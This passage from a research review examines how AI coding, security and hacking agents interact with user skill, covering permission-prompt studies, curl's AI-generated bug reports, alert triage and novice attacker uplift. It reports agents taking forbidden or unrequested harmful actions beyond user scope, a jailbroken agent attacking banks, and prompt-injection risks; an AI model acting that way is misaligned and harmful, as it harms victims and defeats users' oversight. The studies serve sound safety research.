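or about 41% more actions per prompt, instead of the 140% in the raw figures. Experts still have more to supervise after each instruction.

A person's occupation made less difference. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else. For at least partial success, the figures were 89% and 88%. So someone who understands the problem can often get a working program without a coding background.

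Some of the link between expertise and success may come from how the researchers measured them. Asking the agent to run tests makes a user look more expert, and it also makes the record more likely to contain a passing test. A session that goes badly may also make the user look like a novice, because the agent has more reason to correct them. Novices also did worse on the looser measure of success, which does not require hard evidence, but that measure also depends on a model's reading of the same conversation.

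A session can also count as a verified success when the code it produced is insecure. If the salon owner confirmed that the booking page worked, her session would count even though customers could still read each other's details.

### A dangerous command among the prompts

Before changing Claude Code's default, Anthropic tested whether people notice a dangerous permission request. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it would measure. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The dangerous command did not run, even if the tester approved it. Anthropic gave the same commands to its automated review.

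The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), while the automated review blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reported how often the two disagreed, which is enough to work out the full comparison:

| | Review blocked it | Review allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A second check by a person adds little when that person approves almost everything. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the review missed. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), six more than the review stopped alone.

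Testers did worse later in a session, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. The automated review did equally well throughout. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. Some of the decline could come from people who click through prompts quickly and reach their fiftieth sooner, though fatigue is a plausible explanation.

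The testers may have been less careful than usual because they were working in an environment set up for the study, where a destructive command could not harm anything they owned. Anthropic was also evaluating its own product and had a commercial interest in users accepting the new default. The review's 89% applies to clearly dangerous commands, which are presumably the easiest to recognize.

Anthropic did not break down the results by programming, security or tool experience. Given the average, experienced testers refused at most 27% of the commands if they made up half the group, but they could have refused every one if they made up only a tenth. The test therefore shows that the testers did badly overall, but not whether the experts among them did. The testers' background is also vague. The article calls them "professional testers", while a chart caption quoted in *Auto mode is now the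 default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) calls them "paid developers".

Willison, an independent software developer, agreed that automated review is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but he noted that it missed 11% of the commands. He also wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims. He was especially worried about attackers who hide instructions in material the agent reads. For example, the instructions for a software package might tell the agent to run a second package that steals data. He did not see how any automated review could prevent this.

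Automated review also looks better in records of real use, though the comparison is weaker. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose the mode themselves, so the two groups may also have been doing different work.

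### Laypeople who did better

People may still be able to judge an agent's actions, despite the low score in Anthropic's test. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through 18 everyday actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. For example, the assistant might read the user's bank transactions or buy a $25 airport lounge pass.

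Laypeople who had to approve every action blocked about 60% of the seven that should have been refused. They did far better than Anthropic's testers, but their task was easier. They saw only 18 prompts, each of which explained the action in plain language, and more than a third of the actions deserved to be refused, which gave them a reason to stay alert.

In another group, an automated review let eight actions through and referred ten to the user, including all seven that went too far. Users blocked only 54% of those seven. A review that refers difficult cases to the user therefore protects them only when they make the right decision.

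A third group wrote standing rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They blocked only about 40%. For most categories they chose to be asked each time, and they usually said yes when asked. Yan added participants to this group after the initial random assignment, so the comparison is not fully randomized. Still, the result gives little reason to expect people to protect themselves by writing rules in advance.

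### Limits that only the user knows

Automated review does much worse when the user's request is ambiguous. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the reviews built into Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on 128 maintenance tasks whose wording deliberately left out some limits on what the agent could do. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files but did not say whose. The answer key allowed the agent to delete only the user's own.

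| Automated review | Forbidden actions it approved | Permitted actions it blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

None of the three blocked forbidden actions significantly more often than permitted ones. Stronger reviewing models did not reliably help, because 132 of the 143 forbidden actions broke a limit that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had looked up.

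The researchers then added a sentence stating the limits, such as whose files the agent could delete. On the same actions, the reviews now approved only 8% to 26% of the forbidden ones and blocked 2% to 3% of the permitted ones. When the agents restarted the tasks with the limits included, they proposed no forbidden actions in 384 runs.

These sentences came from the answer key, so they contained every relevant limit. A real user would probably forget some, but needs only domain expertise to state many of the limits. The salon owner, for example, can tell the agent not to touch any booking made by a real customer.

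### Steering and approving

Skill seems to help users most in steering the agent towards what they want. When Wu, Wermke and colleagues asked developers why they intervened, 65% said the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, while 34% said it was about to run a risky command. Hitzig and colleagues' results suggest that people who understand the task are also better at helping an agent recover after something goes wrong.

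Users also seem to pay more attention to questions about the work than to questions about single commands. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of its permission requests. The 3% alone is not evidence of carelessness, because most requests are harmless and even a perfect supervisor would approve nearly all of them. But users can apply what they know about the task when they review a plan, while a permission prompt may follow dozens of other technical questions.

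There is little evidence that skill helps with these repeated approvals. An expert can recognize a command that would erase a database, which the salon owner cannot, but this makes no difference if the expert has stopped reading. Automated review does not depend on the user's attention or ability to read code, which is one argument for giving everyone the same protection. It still cannot identify which bookings are real unless someone provides that information.

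## AI security tools in defensive work

Defenders use AI tools to search code for vulnerabilities and to sort alerts about possible attacks. In both jobs, someone has to check what the tool flags. A line of code that looks dangerous may be harmless because another part of the program prevents the problem, and a login from abroad may only mean that an employee is on holiday. Dismissing a real finding leaves the flaw or the intruder in place, while checking a false one wastes time, often that of someone other than the person who ran the tool.

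### Junk reports at curl

curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet. It runs in phones, cars, televisions and game consoles, perhaps thirty billion installations in all, according to its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg (*curl up 2026 summary*, 2026). He and a few other maintainers check every vulnerability report the project receives, and he writes about the reports in public.

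From April 2019, curl offered a bug bounty, a reward for reporting a real vulnerability, through the platform HackerOne. Chatbots later let people write a plausible report in minutes without understanding the code. Junk reports, known as "AI slop", became a serious burden during 2025 because maintainers had to study the code to establish that a reported flaw did not exist. ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions* reports that curl received seven submissions within sixteen hours in January 2026.

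Stenberg tried several remedies, according to LWN, a news site about free software. He added a question about AI use to the submission form, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting they had used it. He banned submitters, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat. He finally ended the bounty on January 31, 2026, and in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (Stenberg, 2026) called this "an attempt to reduce the terror reporting".

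The maintainers did not know how skilled these reporters were, because most people who report a flaw to curl are doing so for the first time and many use pseudonyms. The reports show only that the senders had not checked the AI's claims. Many probably lacked the skill to check them, but an expert could also send unchecked output in the hope of a reward.

### The cost of checking

Suppose curl receives 100 reports, of which 5 are real, and a maintainer needs three hours to check each report (these numbers are invented). The maintainers spend 300 hours checking to find 5 real bugs, or 60 hours per real bug.

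If the reporters check their findings first, the cost depends on how well they can tell real ones from false ones. Let s be the share of real findings that a reporter sends on and f the share of false ones. There are 19 false findings for every real one, so

maintainers' hours per real bug = 3 × (1 + 19 × f ÷ s).

| Reporter's filter | Reports sent | Real bugs among them | Maintainers' hours | Hours per real bug |
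|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 5 | 300 | 60 |
| Drops 80% of false findings, keeps all real ones | 24 | 5 | 72 | 14.4 |
| Drops 80% of false findings and one real one | 23 | 4 | 69 | 17.25 |
| Drops half of everything at random | 50 | 2.5 | 150 | 60 |

A reporter who cannot judge the findings does not help by sending fewer of them. In the last row, the maintainers have half as much work, but half the real bugs go unreported.

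Filtering can increase the total work. If the reporter in the second row also needs three hours per finding, reporter and maintainers together spend 372 hours instead of 300. But the reporter, who chose to run the tool, now does most of that work, and a project has many more potential reporters than maintainers.

A bounty can make it profitable to submit bug reports without checking them. If a real bug earns $500 and each report costs $1, someone who sends 100 reports with one real bug makes $400, while the maintainers lose 300 hours. Ending the bounty removes this profit, but it also ends payment for careful researchers.

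### What skilled researchers found

In the same months, other people used AI to find real problems in curl. Two researchers ran the AI security tools ZeroPath and AISLE on its code and sent the maintainers a list of 809 potential issues. According to Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] October 17, 2025*, about 15% were real problems, which the project fixed. That is about 120 fixes, though not all the problems were vulnerabilities.

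So the researchers' list also contained far more false findings than real ones. But they presented the findings as possibilities and kept working with the maintainers afterwards. By contrast, LWN quotes Stenberg complaining that people submitting bounty reports called every flaw critical.

Stenberg (2025) wrote in *[Daniel's week] December 13, 2025* that two of that week's six submissions were clearly slop and one was a real vulnerability. AI-powered tools had found that vulnerability and two others that were also awaiting publication. By May 2026, ZeroPath, AISLE and OpenAI's Codex Security had led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes, including fixes for perhaps a dozen or more published vulnerabilities.

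### Better reports and more work

The slop had largely stopped by spring 2026. Stenberg dated the change to March in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) and wrote that 15% to 16% of reports now described a confirmed vulnerability, at least as high a share as in 2024. Nearly all the reporters used AI. When he asked on social media, maintainers of more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, described the same trend.

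Reports also came in faster. By late May, curl was receiving more than one a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. In the invented example, suppose that reports rise from 100 to 400 and the share of real ones from 5% to 15%. Finding each real bug then takes only 20 hours of checking, but the maintainers spend 1,200 hours on checking in total instead of 300. They also have 60 bugs to repair instead of 5. For each vulnerability, curl's maintainers write a patch, work out when the flaw first appeared and publish an explanation.

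Stenberg already worked more than 50 hours a week, and in May he wrote that his wife had expressed concern about his hours for the first time. The project accepted no vulnerability reports in July. Within days, the maintainers felt relieved and returned to work they enjoyed, but the reports resumed in August.

Since October 26, curl has asked people to report minor vulnerabilities publicly, so that outsiders can help assess and fix them. In *curl on OSS-Scanner* and other posts from that autumn, Stenberg acknowledges that this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit a flaw before users receive the fix. The policy shifts some of the burden from the maintainers to curl's users. By November, the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026.

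### The reporter's skill and the model's

Within about two months, curl ended its bounty and both left and rejoined HackerOne, and the AI tools improved. Stenberg told etn.se, in *New problem*, that better tools were the main reason for the better reports. HackerOne had done nothing new that could explain them, and many projects that do not use it saw the same change. The end of curl's bounty cannot explain better reports to the Linux kernel either. More skilled researchers may have taken up AI at about this time, which would have improved reports everywhere.

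The reports from late 2025 are better evidence that skill mattered, because good and bad ones arrived in the same months. But skill was probably not the only difference, since the successful researchers had specialized security tools that those who sent bad reports may not have used.

By late 2026, expert users' reports were no more likely to be confirmed as vulnerabilities than everyone else's. In May, someone with access to Mythos, an Anthropic model then available only to selected organizations, ran it on curl. It listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, but after several hours of checking, the maintainers accepted one. An engineer from the security company Trail of Bits spent a week on the code in cooperation with OpenAI and reported 22 issues. By the time of Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*, the maintainers were treating one of them as a vulnerability. In November, Anthropic's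 OSS Scanner, a service that checks important free software, reported 45 vulnerabilities, and the maintainers confirmed five (11%). All these reports were about curl's already heavily checked code, and the maintainers had raised their standard for a vulnerability by November, so the shares are only roughly comparable.

The mistakes have also changed. Slop described flaws that did not exist, but 36 of the scanner's 40 rejected findings were real bugs that the maintainers did not consider security problems. Three others were not bugs. For the last one, the scanner suggested a repair that would have created the vulnerability it reported, and a novice might have applied that repair.

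AI tools can now often produce a reproducer, a small program that triggers the fault. This used to be a hard part of a reporter's job, but Stenberg writes that it now takes "just a prompt or two". The tools are worse at deciding whether a fault could hurt anyone, which human reporters also misjudge. Many recent reports involve combinations of settings that no real application would use, or behaviour that curl's documentation already warns about.

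Stenberg advises people who report security flaws to write the first paragraph of the report themselves and explain the problem in a few sentences. Anyone who cannot do so has not understood the flaw well enough to report it. This test is easy to apply, and passing it requires an understanding of the flaw rather than years of experience.

Better tools also found a more serious flaw. In September, an Anthropic researcher using OSS Scanner reported that a malicious server could, under unusual conditions, run its own code on a user's machine. The maintainers rated the flaw's severity high, the first such rating since 2023, and brought the next release forward by two weeks. In May, Stenberg had seen no evidence that Mythos was much better than earlier tools and had called the excitement about it mainly marketing.

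### Filtering without an expert

If neither the reporter nor the maintainer has time to check the findings, an AI could discard the false ones. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026) explains why this is harder than confirming the real ones. A single run that triggers a bug proves it is real, but safely dismissing a warning requires knowing that no possible run would trigger the bug.

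The researchers tested this on 200 automated warnings about Android drivers, the code that connects the operating system to a device's hardware. Forty were confirmed bugs. Methods that let an AI decide which warnings to discard also discarded real bugs with every model tested. The researchers' system, EVIDENT, uses AI only to gather the relevant code and set up a test. A conventional analysis program then checks whether it can prove the reported error impossible.

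EVIDENT removed 49% to 64% of the 160 false alarms, depending on which of four models it used, and none of the confirmed bugs. At three hours per warning, checking time per real bug would fall from 15 hours to between 7 and 9. A project could run such a filter on every incoming warning, regardless of the sender's skill.

### Novices and experts studying programs

One experiment directly compared novices and experts at reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code. Defenders often have to do this, for example to study a virus. In *Decompiling the Synergy*, Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026) gave 24 novices and 24 experts two puzzles in the style of hacking competitions. For each puzzle, participants had to explain how to obtain a secret that a program protected. They had an AI assistant for one puzzle, chosen at random, and worked without it on the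 other. The researchers scored each explanation from 0 to 8 and divided the score by the minutes spent.

Novices scored about 0.07 points per minute with AI and 0.04 without it, a gain of 98% before rounding. Their rate with AI was not significantly different from the experts', and AI made no significant difference to the experts. AI therefore appears to have greatly narrowed the gap between novices and experts, but the size of the novices' gain is uncertain because the paper elsewhere gives their rate without AI as 0.06, which would make the gain much smaller.

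The scoring also favoured AI's strength at naming standard algorithms, such as common encryption methods, which accounted for five of the 14 specific points on the two scoring lists. The AI named functions of this kind correctly 85% of the time, compared with 66% for people. It was no better than people at naming the programs' other functions.

The AI was also bad at finding vulnerabilities. Three participants reported a nonexistent memory flaw because the AI had suggested it, and they spent more than three times as long as average on the functions involved. Participants who asked the AI more often to find vulnerabilities tended to understand the program less, although those who were already struggling may have asked more. Previous experience with AI in this kind of work made no measurable difference to performance.

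The participants used models from 2024, such as GPT-4o. The curl project's experience suggests that newer models report fewer nonexistent flaws, but a new experiment is needed to test whether they still help novices more than experts.

### Sorting alerts

Large organizations have a security operations centre, where analysts decide which alerts need action. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes one at a university, where most of the 10 to 20 analysts were students. They gathered evidence from logs, decided whether the activity was harmless, and escalated the cases that were not. Besides following procedures, they had to know the university's systems, its users and its recurring false alarms. An outside security expert would lack this domain expertise on the first day.

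*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) found that most practitioners valued language models for repetitive work such as writing reports, but a majority rejected them for detecting and analysing attacks. Overreliance was a central concern.

In the most informative trial, Microsoft tested its own product. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), 167 professional analysts each sorted 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. One group saw an AI agent's verdicts and explanations, and a control group worked without AI. A third group received the emails in the AI's order, most suspicious first, without knowing that an AI was involved.

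The AI had judged all the original emails correctly, so Bono planted errors. Each analyst's queue contained one malicious email that the AI called harmless and one harmless email that it called malicious. The analysts who saw the verdicts knew that about 5% of "not malicious" verdicts and 20% of "malicious" ones were wrong.

| Email | AI's verdict | Analysts' errors without AI | Analysts' errors with AI |
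|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Malicious | 18% | 12% |
| Harmless | Harmless | 35% | 14% |
| Harmless | Malicious (wrong) | 48% | 54% |
| Malicious | Harmless (wrong) | 17% | 46% |

The differences in the first and third rows could be due to chance. The other two show that analysts became less suspicious of any email the AI had cleared. This prevented many false alarms, but they also missed malicious emails far more often when the AI was wrong.

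Microsoft's headline result is that analysts found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute with the agent. This assumes that the agent makes no mistakes and closes every email it considers harmless, so that analysts never see those emails. The shorter queue accounts for 83% of the gain. If the agent is 80% accurate and the queue contains more malicious emails, the gain falls to about 3 times.

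Bono recommends automatically closing emails the AI has cleared, because analysts mostly agree with the AI about them. But in the trial, analysts who saw the AI's advice caught 54% of the malicious emails it had wrongly cleared, and automatic closing would catch none.

Suppose employees report 1,000 emails, of which 120 are malicious, and the AI clears 880, including 24 of the malicious ones. At two minutes per email, analysts who saw the AI's verdicts would need about 29 hours to review the cleared emails and would catch 13 of the 24, or one every two and a quarter hours. Analysts who did not see the verdicts would catch about 20 but raise about 300 false alarms instead of 120. An organization that could lose millions to one successful malicious email might reasonably pay for either review.

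Bono recorded the analysts' experience but did not report whether the AI affected junior and senior analysts differently. People with less than a year's experience caught more malicious emails, by 8 to 9 percentage points, perhaps because junior analysts do more of this work every day. Among those who saw the AI's advice, only 11 had less than a year's experience and 19 had more than three years'. Each judged only one email that the AI had wrongly cleared, so even a published comparison could not have shown which group was easier to mislead.

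Other trials provide even less evidence about experience. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025), analysts who used a product from Dropzone AI finished two simulated investigations 45% to 61% faster. The alliance also reports 22% to 29% higher accuracy. But Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes Beyond the Hype* (2025) gives accuracy rates of 97% with AI and 86% without it in one investigation, and 85% and 81% in the other. Those are relative gains of only 13% and 5%, so the alliance's accuracy figures may measure something else.

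Non-experts can benefit too. *ContextBuddy* (2025) tested an assistant that suggests which background information to consult about an alert, and non-experts who used it were 21% more accurate and 24% faster. *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and colleagues, 2025) found that when people who were not security analysts used AI, they raised fewer false alarms about emails and missed fewer intrusions in network traffic records. They also tended to accept the AI's confident answers, whether right or wrong.

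Tariq and colleagues used old models, and each person judged only three emails or two traffic samples with AI and the same number without it. In the traffic task, everyone worked alone first, so practice could explain some of the improvement. The email task varied the order, and there were signs that people did better alone after working with the AI. Three emails are too few to establish that anyone had learned to recognize an attack, but if they had, it would be an encouraging contrast to Shen and Tamkin's programmers, who learned less with AI.

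## How AI changes what unskilled attackers can do

AI can help untrained people detect intrusions, but it can also help them carry out intrusions, which puts the public at risk. Security professionals use the term "script kiddie" for someone who attacks with programs that other people wrote. AI can now write such programs on request, and an AI agent can also run them.

### Measuring a person's uplift

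Researchers usually measure attackers' uplift with "capture the flag" challenges. The organizers hide a piece of text, the flag, in a system built for the purpose, and participants prove that they got in by submitting it. Some participants have AI and others do not:

uplift in percentage points = share who succeed with AI − share who succeed without it

The difference works better here than the ratio, because few novices succeed alone.

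This formula does not include the model's score when working alone. A model that solves 60 of 100 challenges by itself adds nothing to the success rate of an expert who could already solve those 60, and it may add little for a novice who misreads its answers or gives up at an error message. But a model that cannot finish any challenge alone may provide the one step a person was missing.

In Meta's *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), 31 security experts and 31 technical employees without security expertise each spent an hour on a challenge with a search engine, then an hour on a different challenge with the search engine and the AI model Llama 3. Because the hour with AI always came second, practice could raise the second score and tiredness could lower it, regardless of the AI's effect. Randomly assigning people to work with or without AI avoids this problem.

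A single pass-or-fail result also doesn't show how people reached it. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) recommends measuring success at several points in a task and watching how people use the AI. In that study, the AI gave some volunteers false details about the laboratory equipment, which caused considerable confusion.

### RAND's trial with chatbots

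The UK AI Security Institute commissioned RAND to run a randomized trial with less skilled attackers in mind. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, in which 157 people took part between September 2025 and January 2026. Half could use leading 2025 models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and half worked without AI. The challenges included three attack chains, each covering an attack from beginning to end.

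On the trial's easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among participants with a technical background. Most of the trial's uplift estimates were not statistically significant. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI, so we can't tell from those results which group gained more.

Some invented numbers illustrate how little a trial of this size can establish. Suppose each of the four groups had 40 people, and that without AI 20% of the novices and 50% of the technical participants finished the easiest chain. With the gains RAND measured, the 95% range for the novices' gain would be about −1 to +37 points. Their gain was 13 points larger than the technical participants', and the 95% range for that difference would be about −16 to +42 points. The trial therefore suggests skill levelling but is also compatible with AI widening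 the gap.

Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI as without it, and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast. These differences could be due to chance.

The novices gained most from AI on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift and think AI gave people basic skills, motivation to continue, or both. Its help varied across the later steps. Model refusals slowed some participants, so the results apply to models with safeguards on.

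*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) describes a similar effect in one student, who was also one of the researchers. She had about six years' experience of operating computer systems but had never tried hacking. An AI agent made it easier to start by giving her an overview of unfamiliar tools and a structure to follow, though she also had to learn when to trust the agent. Because this is one person's experience, it cannot show how common the effect is.

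*Script Kiddie Uplift*, a smaller experiment by Che, Poveda and colleagues, found somewhat clearer gains for novices. It covered 101 attempts by 38 novices at eight tasks. Novices given AI-written code got 0.88 steps further on average than those who had only the internet, with a 95% range from 0.16 to 1.71. A separate task-by-task analysis found no statistically significant difference.

Among participants who completed tasks both with and without AI, those below the 60th percentile closed 47% of their gap to the top performers when they used AI. Part of this may be regression to the mean. If the percentiles were based on the attempts without AI, some of the low scorers had done unusually badly by chance and would have improved anyway.

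### The same challenges with an agent

RAND then gave its challenges to Claude Code, a coding agent, using two Anthropic models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agent solved every challenge (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*).

| | Trial with people | Re-test with an agent |
|---|---|---|
| AI models | Leading models of 2025 | Models available in April 2026 |
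| Who carried out the steps | The participant | The agent |
| Time | Up to eight hours for the harder challenges | Under an hour per challenge |
| Result on the harder challenges | Almost nobody finished | The agent solved them all |
| Cost of using the AI | Not reported | Under $20 for all the challenges |

The researchers put no meaningful security knowledge in their prompts and stepped in only when a process got stuck. In the trial, the AI could tell a novice what to do next, but the novice had to carry out the advice, understand the result and ask a useful question when something failed. In the re-test, the agent did all of this itself.

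The models had also improved, so the comparison does not show how much of the difference came from autonomy. Black Hat MEA's *Have AI agents moved from assistants to autonomous hackers?* describes two rounds of tests by the security company Forescout. In 2025, 55% of the models failed at basic vulnerability research. In 2026, every model completed both research tasks, and half could write a simple working attack program by themselves. To separate the two causes, researchers would have to give one group of novices the 2026 models as chatbots and another group the same models as agents.

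RAND's re-test included no novices. Someone without training would have had to install the agent, notice when it was stuck and decide whether to believe its claim of success. Checking that claim is easy in a contest, where a correct flag confirms success. Real attackers must also choose a target without knowing whether it has a weakness, avoid getting caught and find a way to profit. Sperisen and colleagues expect installation to get easier quickly, partly because chatbots can explain how to do it.

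Earlier runs may also have helped keep the cost low. In one case, a model saved time and money by using progress that a different model had left behind on the same target. Outside a test, a badly repaired break-in would help the next attacker in the same way.

The targets were passive, with no one to notice the agent and lock it out. Success on RAND's challenges also did not mean that a model could complete a longer attack. When the AI Security Institute tested Opus 4.6 on a small, weakly defended simulated company network, the model completed an average of 16 of the attack's 32 steps.

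Newer models have gone much further. In December 2026, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models, with their safeguards disabled, had compromised a better protected network unaided in every completed run. No defenders were responding, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the institute had intended, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

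### Why advice and autonomy may have different effects

One hypothesis is that AI advice helps most when the user has the skill to carry it out, while an AI agent that acts on its own makes the user's skill matter less. A simple model with invented numbers shows how this could happen. An attack has five steps and fails if any step fails. Working alone, a novice gets each step right 30% of the time and an expert 80%. An AI adviser gives the right advice for each step 95% of the time. A novice carries out good advice correctly 60% of the time and an expert 95%. An AI agent gets each step right 95% of the time, regardless of who is using it.

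| Chance of success | Alone | With an adviser | With an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice, one step | 30% | 57% | 95% |
| Expert, one step | 80% | 90% | 95% |
| Novice, five steps | 0.2% | 6% | 77% |
| Expert, five steps | 33% | 60% | 77% |

On the five-step attack, the adviser raises the expert's chance of success by 27 percentage points and the novice's by 6. On a single step, it raises the novice's chance by 27 points and that of the expert, who had less room to improve, by 10. So whether advice helps experts more than novices depends on how long and difficult the task is.

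This may explain why the studies of advice do not support the first half of the hypothesis. AI helped novices more than experts on RAND's easiest chain and in Basque and colleagues' reverse-engineering puzzles, and it helped weaker performers more than stronger ones in Che and colleagues' experiment. All three results come from tasks that at least some novices could finish. AI might help experts more on a longer task that they could finish, but neither group finished RAND's harder chains.

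The agent closes the gap in the table only because the user contributes nothing in this model. An expert could get an agent unstuck at step three, and so do better than 77%. RAND's re-test supports the second half of the hypothesis to the extent that an agent could finish without any security knowledge from the user. An expert's help may still matter a great deal for targets that an agent can only sometimes break into.

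### Agents in a hacking contest

In November 2025, the security training company Hack The Box ran a 72-hour contest in which 120 teams using AI agents under human supervision and 958 human-only teams attempted the same 36 challenges. About 73% of the AI teams solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of the human-only teams. Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025*, published in March 2026, also compared teams by final ranking.

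| Teams compared | AI teams' solve rate ÷ human-only teams' solve rate |
|---|---|
| All active teams | 3.2 |
| Top 25% | 2.84 |
| Top 10% | 2.3 |
| Top 5% | 1.69 |

The weaker teams therefore seem to have gained the most in challenges solved. The best human-only team still beat the best AI team, 36 challenges to 32.

The pattern was reversed for speed. In the top 5%, AI teams solved challenges about four times as fast as human-only teams, but lower-performing AI teams were 12.5% slower than their human-only counterparts. Hack The Box attributes this slowdown to agents that got stuck in loops without a skilled supervisor. Another possible reason is that solving times are recorded only for solved challenges. If AI let weak teams slowly solve challenges they would otherwise have abandoned, their typical time would rise even though they had solved more challenges.

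Overall speed is also uncertain. The company's briefing says AI teams were 43% faster across all teams that solved something, while Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* says they were slightly slower.

Teams chose whether to use agents, which could explain much of the pattern in the table. Connecting an agent to the contest took some technical ability, so casual entrants may have been more likely to sign up without one. More than half of the human-only teams solved nothing. Even if AI helped everyone equally, casual human-only teams would make its advantage look large across the whole field and smaller near the top, where there were few casual entrants.

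The ranking is also a problem because it is based on contest results, which include any help from AI. A weak team that did well with an agent would have counted as strong. The top group may also have been very small, since 5% of 120 AI teams is six.

Results from the company's 2026 contest also suggest self-selection among the top-ranked teams. Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* reports that 17 of the top 25 teams and 33 of the top 100 had agent accounts, which works out to 68% of the top 25 and 21% of the next 75. The company warns that this does not prove agents caused the better results. Agent accounts submitted only 4.2% of the flags, although people may also have used AI through their own accounts.

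Hack The Box calls the weaker teams' gain a "productivity illusion" because beginners can solve more challenges without learning to check the AI's work. Not being able to check it is a serious concern for a company that hires them as defenders, but it hinders attackers less, because they need only one attempt to work and do not need to understand why it did.

### Real attacks by people with little skill

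Low-skilled people have broken into organizations with the help of AI agents. *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* (Fadilpašić, June 2026) reports that a novice breached 14 companies while the agents did most of the work.

In November, the security company SOCRadar reconstructed another campaign. Faisal reports in *A Low-Skilled Hacker Let a Jailbroken AI Agent Rob European Banks* that its operator, who had little technical skill, gave an agent 1,801 orders in misspelled French over nine days. The agent wrote the tools it needed and attacked more than 50 European banks, insurers and town halls.

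Both attackers made beginners' mistakes. The June attacker left serious gaps in his work, and the French speaker kept his orders and 10 gigabytes of stolen data on a server that anyone could open. An agent can therefore make up for its user's lack of hacking skill without making the user careful. This carelessness helps investigators, but it can also hurt the victims again, because other criminals could have copied the data.

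These mistakes also affect which cases become public. Investigators can read the prompts of an attacker who leaves them on an open server, but a careful attacker leaves much less to study. Published cases may therefore make attackers who use AI seem less skilled than they are as a group. A single case also can't show uplift, because nobody knows what the same person would have managed without AI.

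Sometimes the attacker's skill is harder to judge. Reuters' *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* (2026) describes a Chinese-speaking hacker who broke into the websites of more than 100 companies. Researchers put the cost at about $5,000, or less than $50 per company, according to Deccan Chronicle's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Dollars* (2026). Experienced attackers can also save money with agents, so the low cost isn't evidence that the hacker was unskilled.

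In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account for risk, based on the user's intentions and skill, the AI's contribution and the possible harm. The share with at least a medium score rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second. More people with low or moderate skill were using AI during attacks as well as to prepare for them.

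Technical skill was only weakly related to the rest of the score (a correlation of 0.28, or about 8% of the variation). This fits the idea that skill now matters less, but the score does not measure how much AI helped attackers or how much damage they did. Anthropic's own model graded users' skill from their prompts, and users automatically scored higher for using a coding agent. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the increase over the year.

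The account with the highest possible score belonged to a spying campaign that Anthropic disrupted in November 2025. The attackers used Claude Code "as an autonomous operator" rather than as an advisor. They chose the strategy and directed the final theft of data, while the agent did most of the work in between. They had built a system around the model to make this possible, and Guru and colleagues expect such systems to distinguish the most dangerous attackers in future. Building one takes skill, so autonomy may change which skills matter for the most dangerous attackers even as it lets beginners do more.

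### How the number of attackers affects the risk

Small improvements in novices' success rates can add more successful attacks than larger improvements in experts' because there are more novices. In a hypothetical example, 100 experts each attempt 10 attacks a year and 50% succeed, while 10,000 novices each attempt two and 1% succeed. The experts carry out 500 successful attacks and the novices 200. If AI raises the experts' success rate to 60% and the novices' to 5%, the experts add 100 successful attacks and the novices add 800. Each novice attack would probably do less damage, but novices might also attack small targets, such as a salon, that no expert would bother with.

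AI may also lead more people to try. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) measures this as

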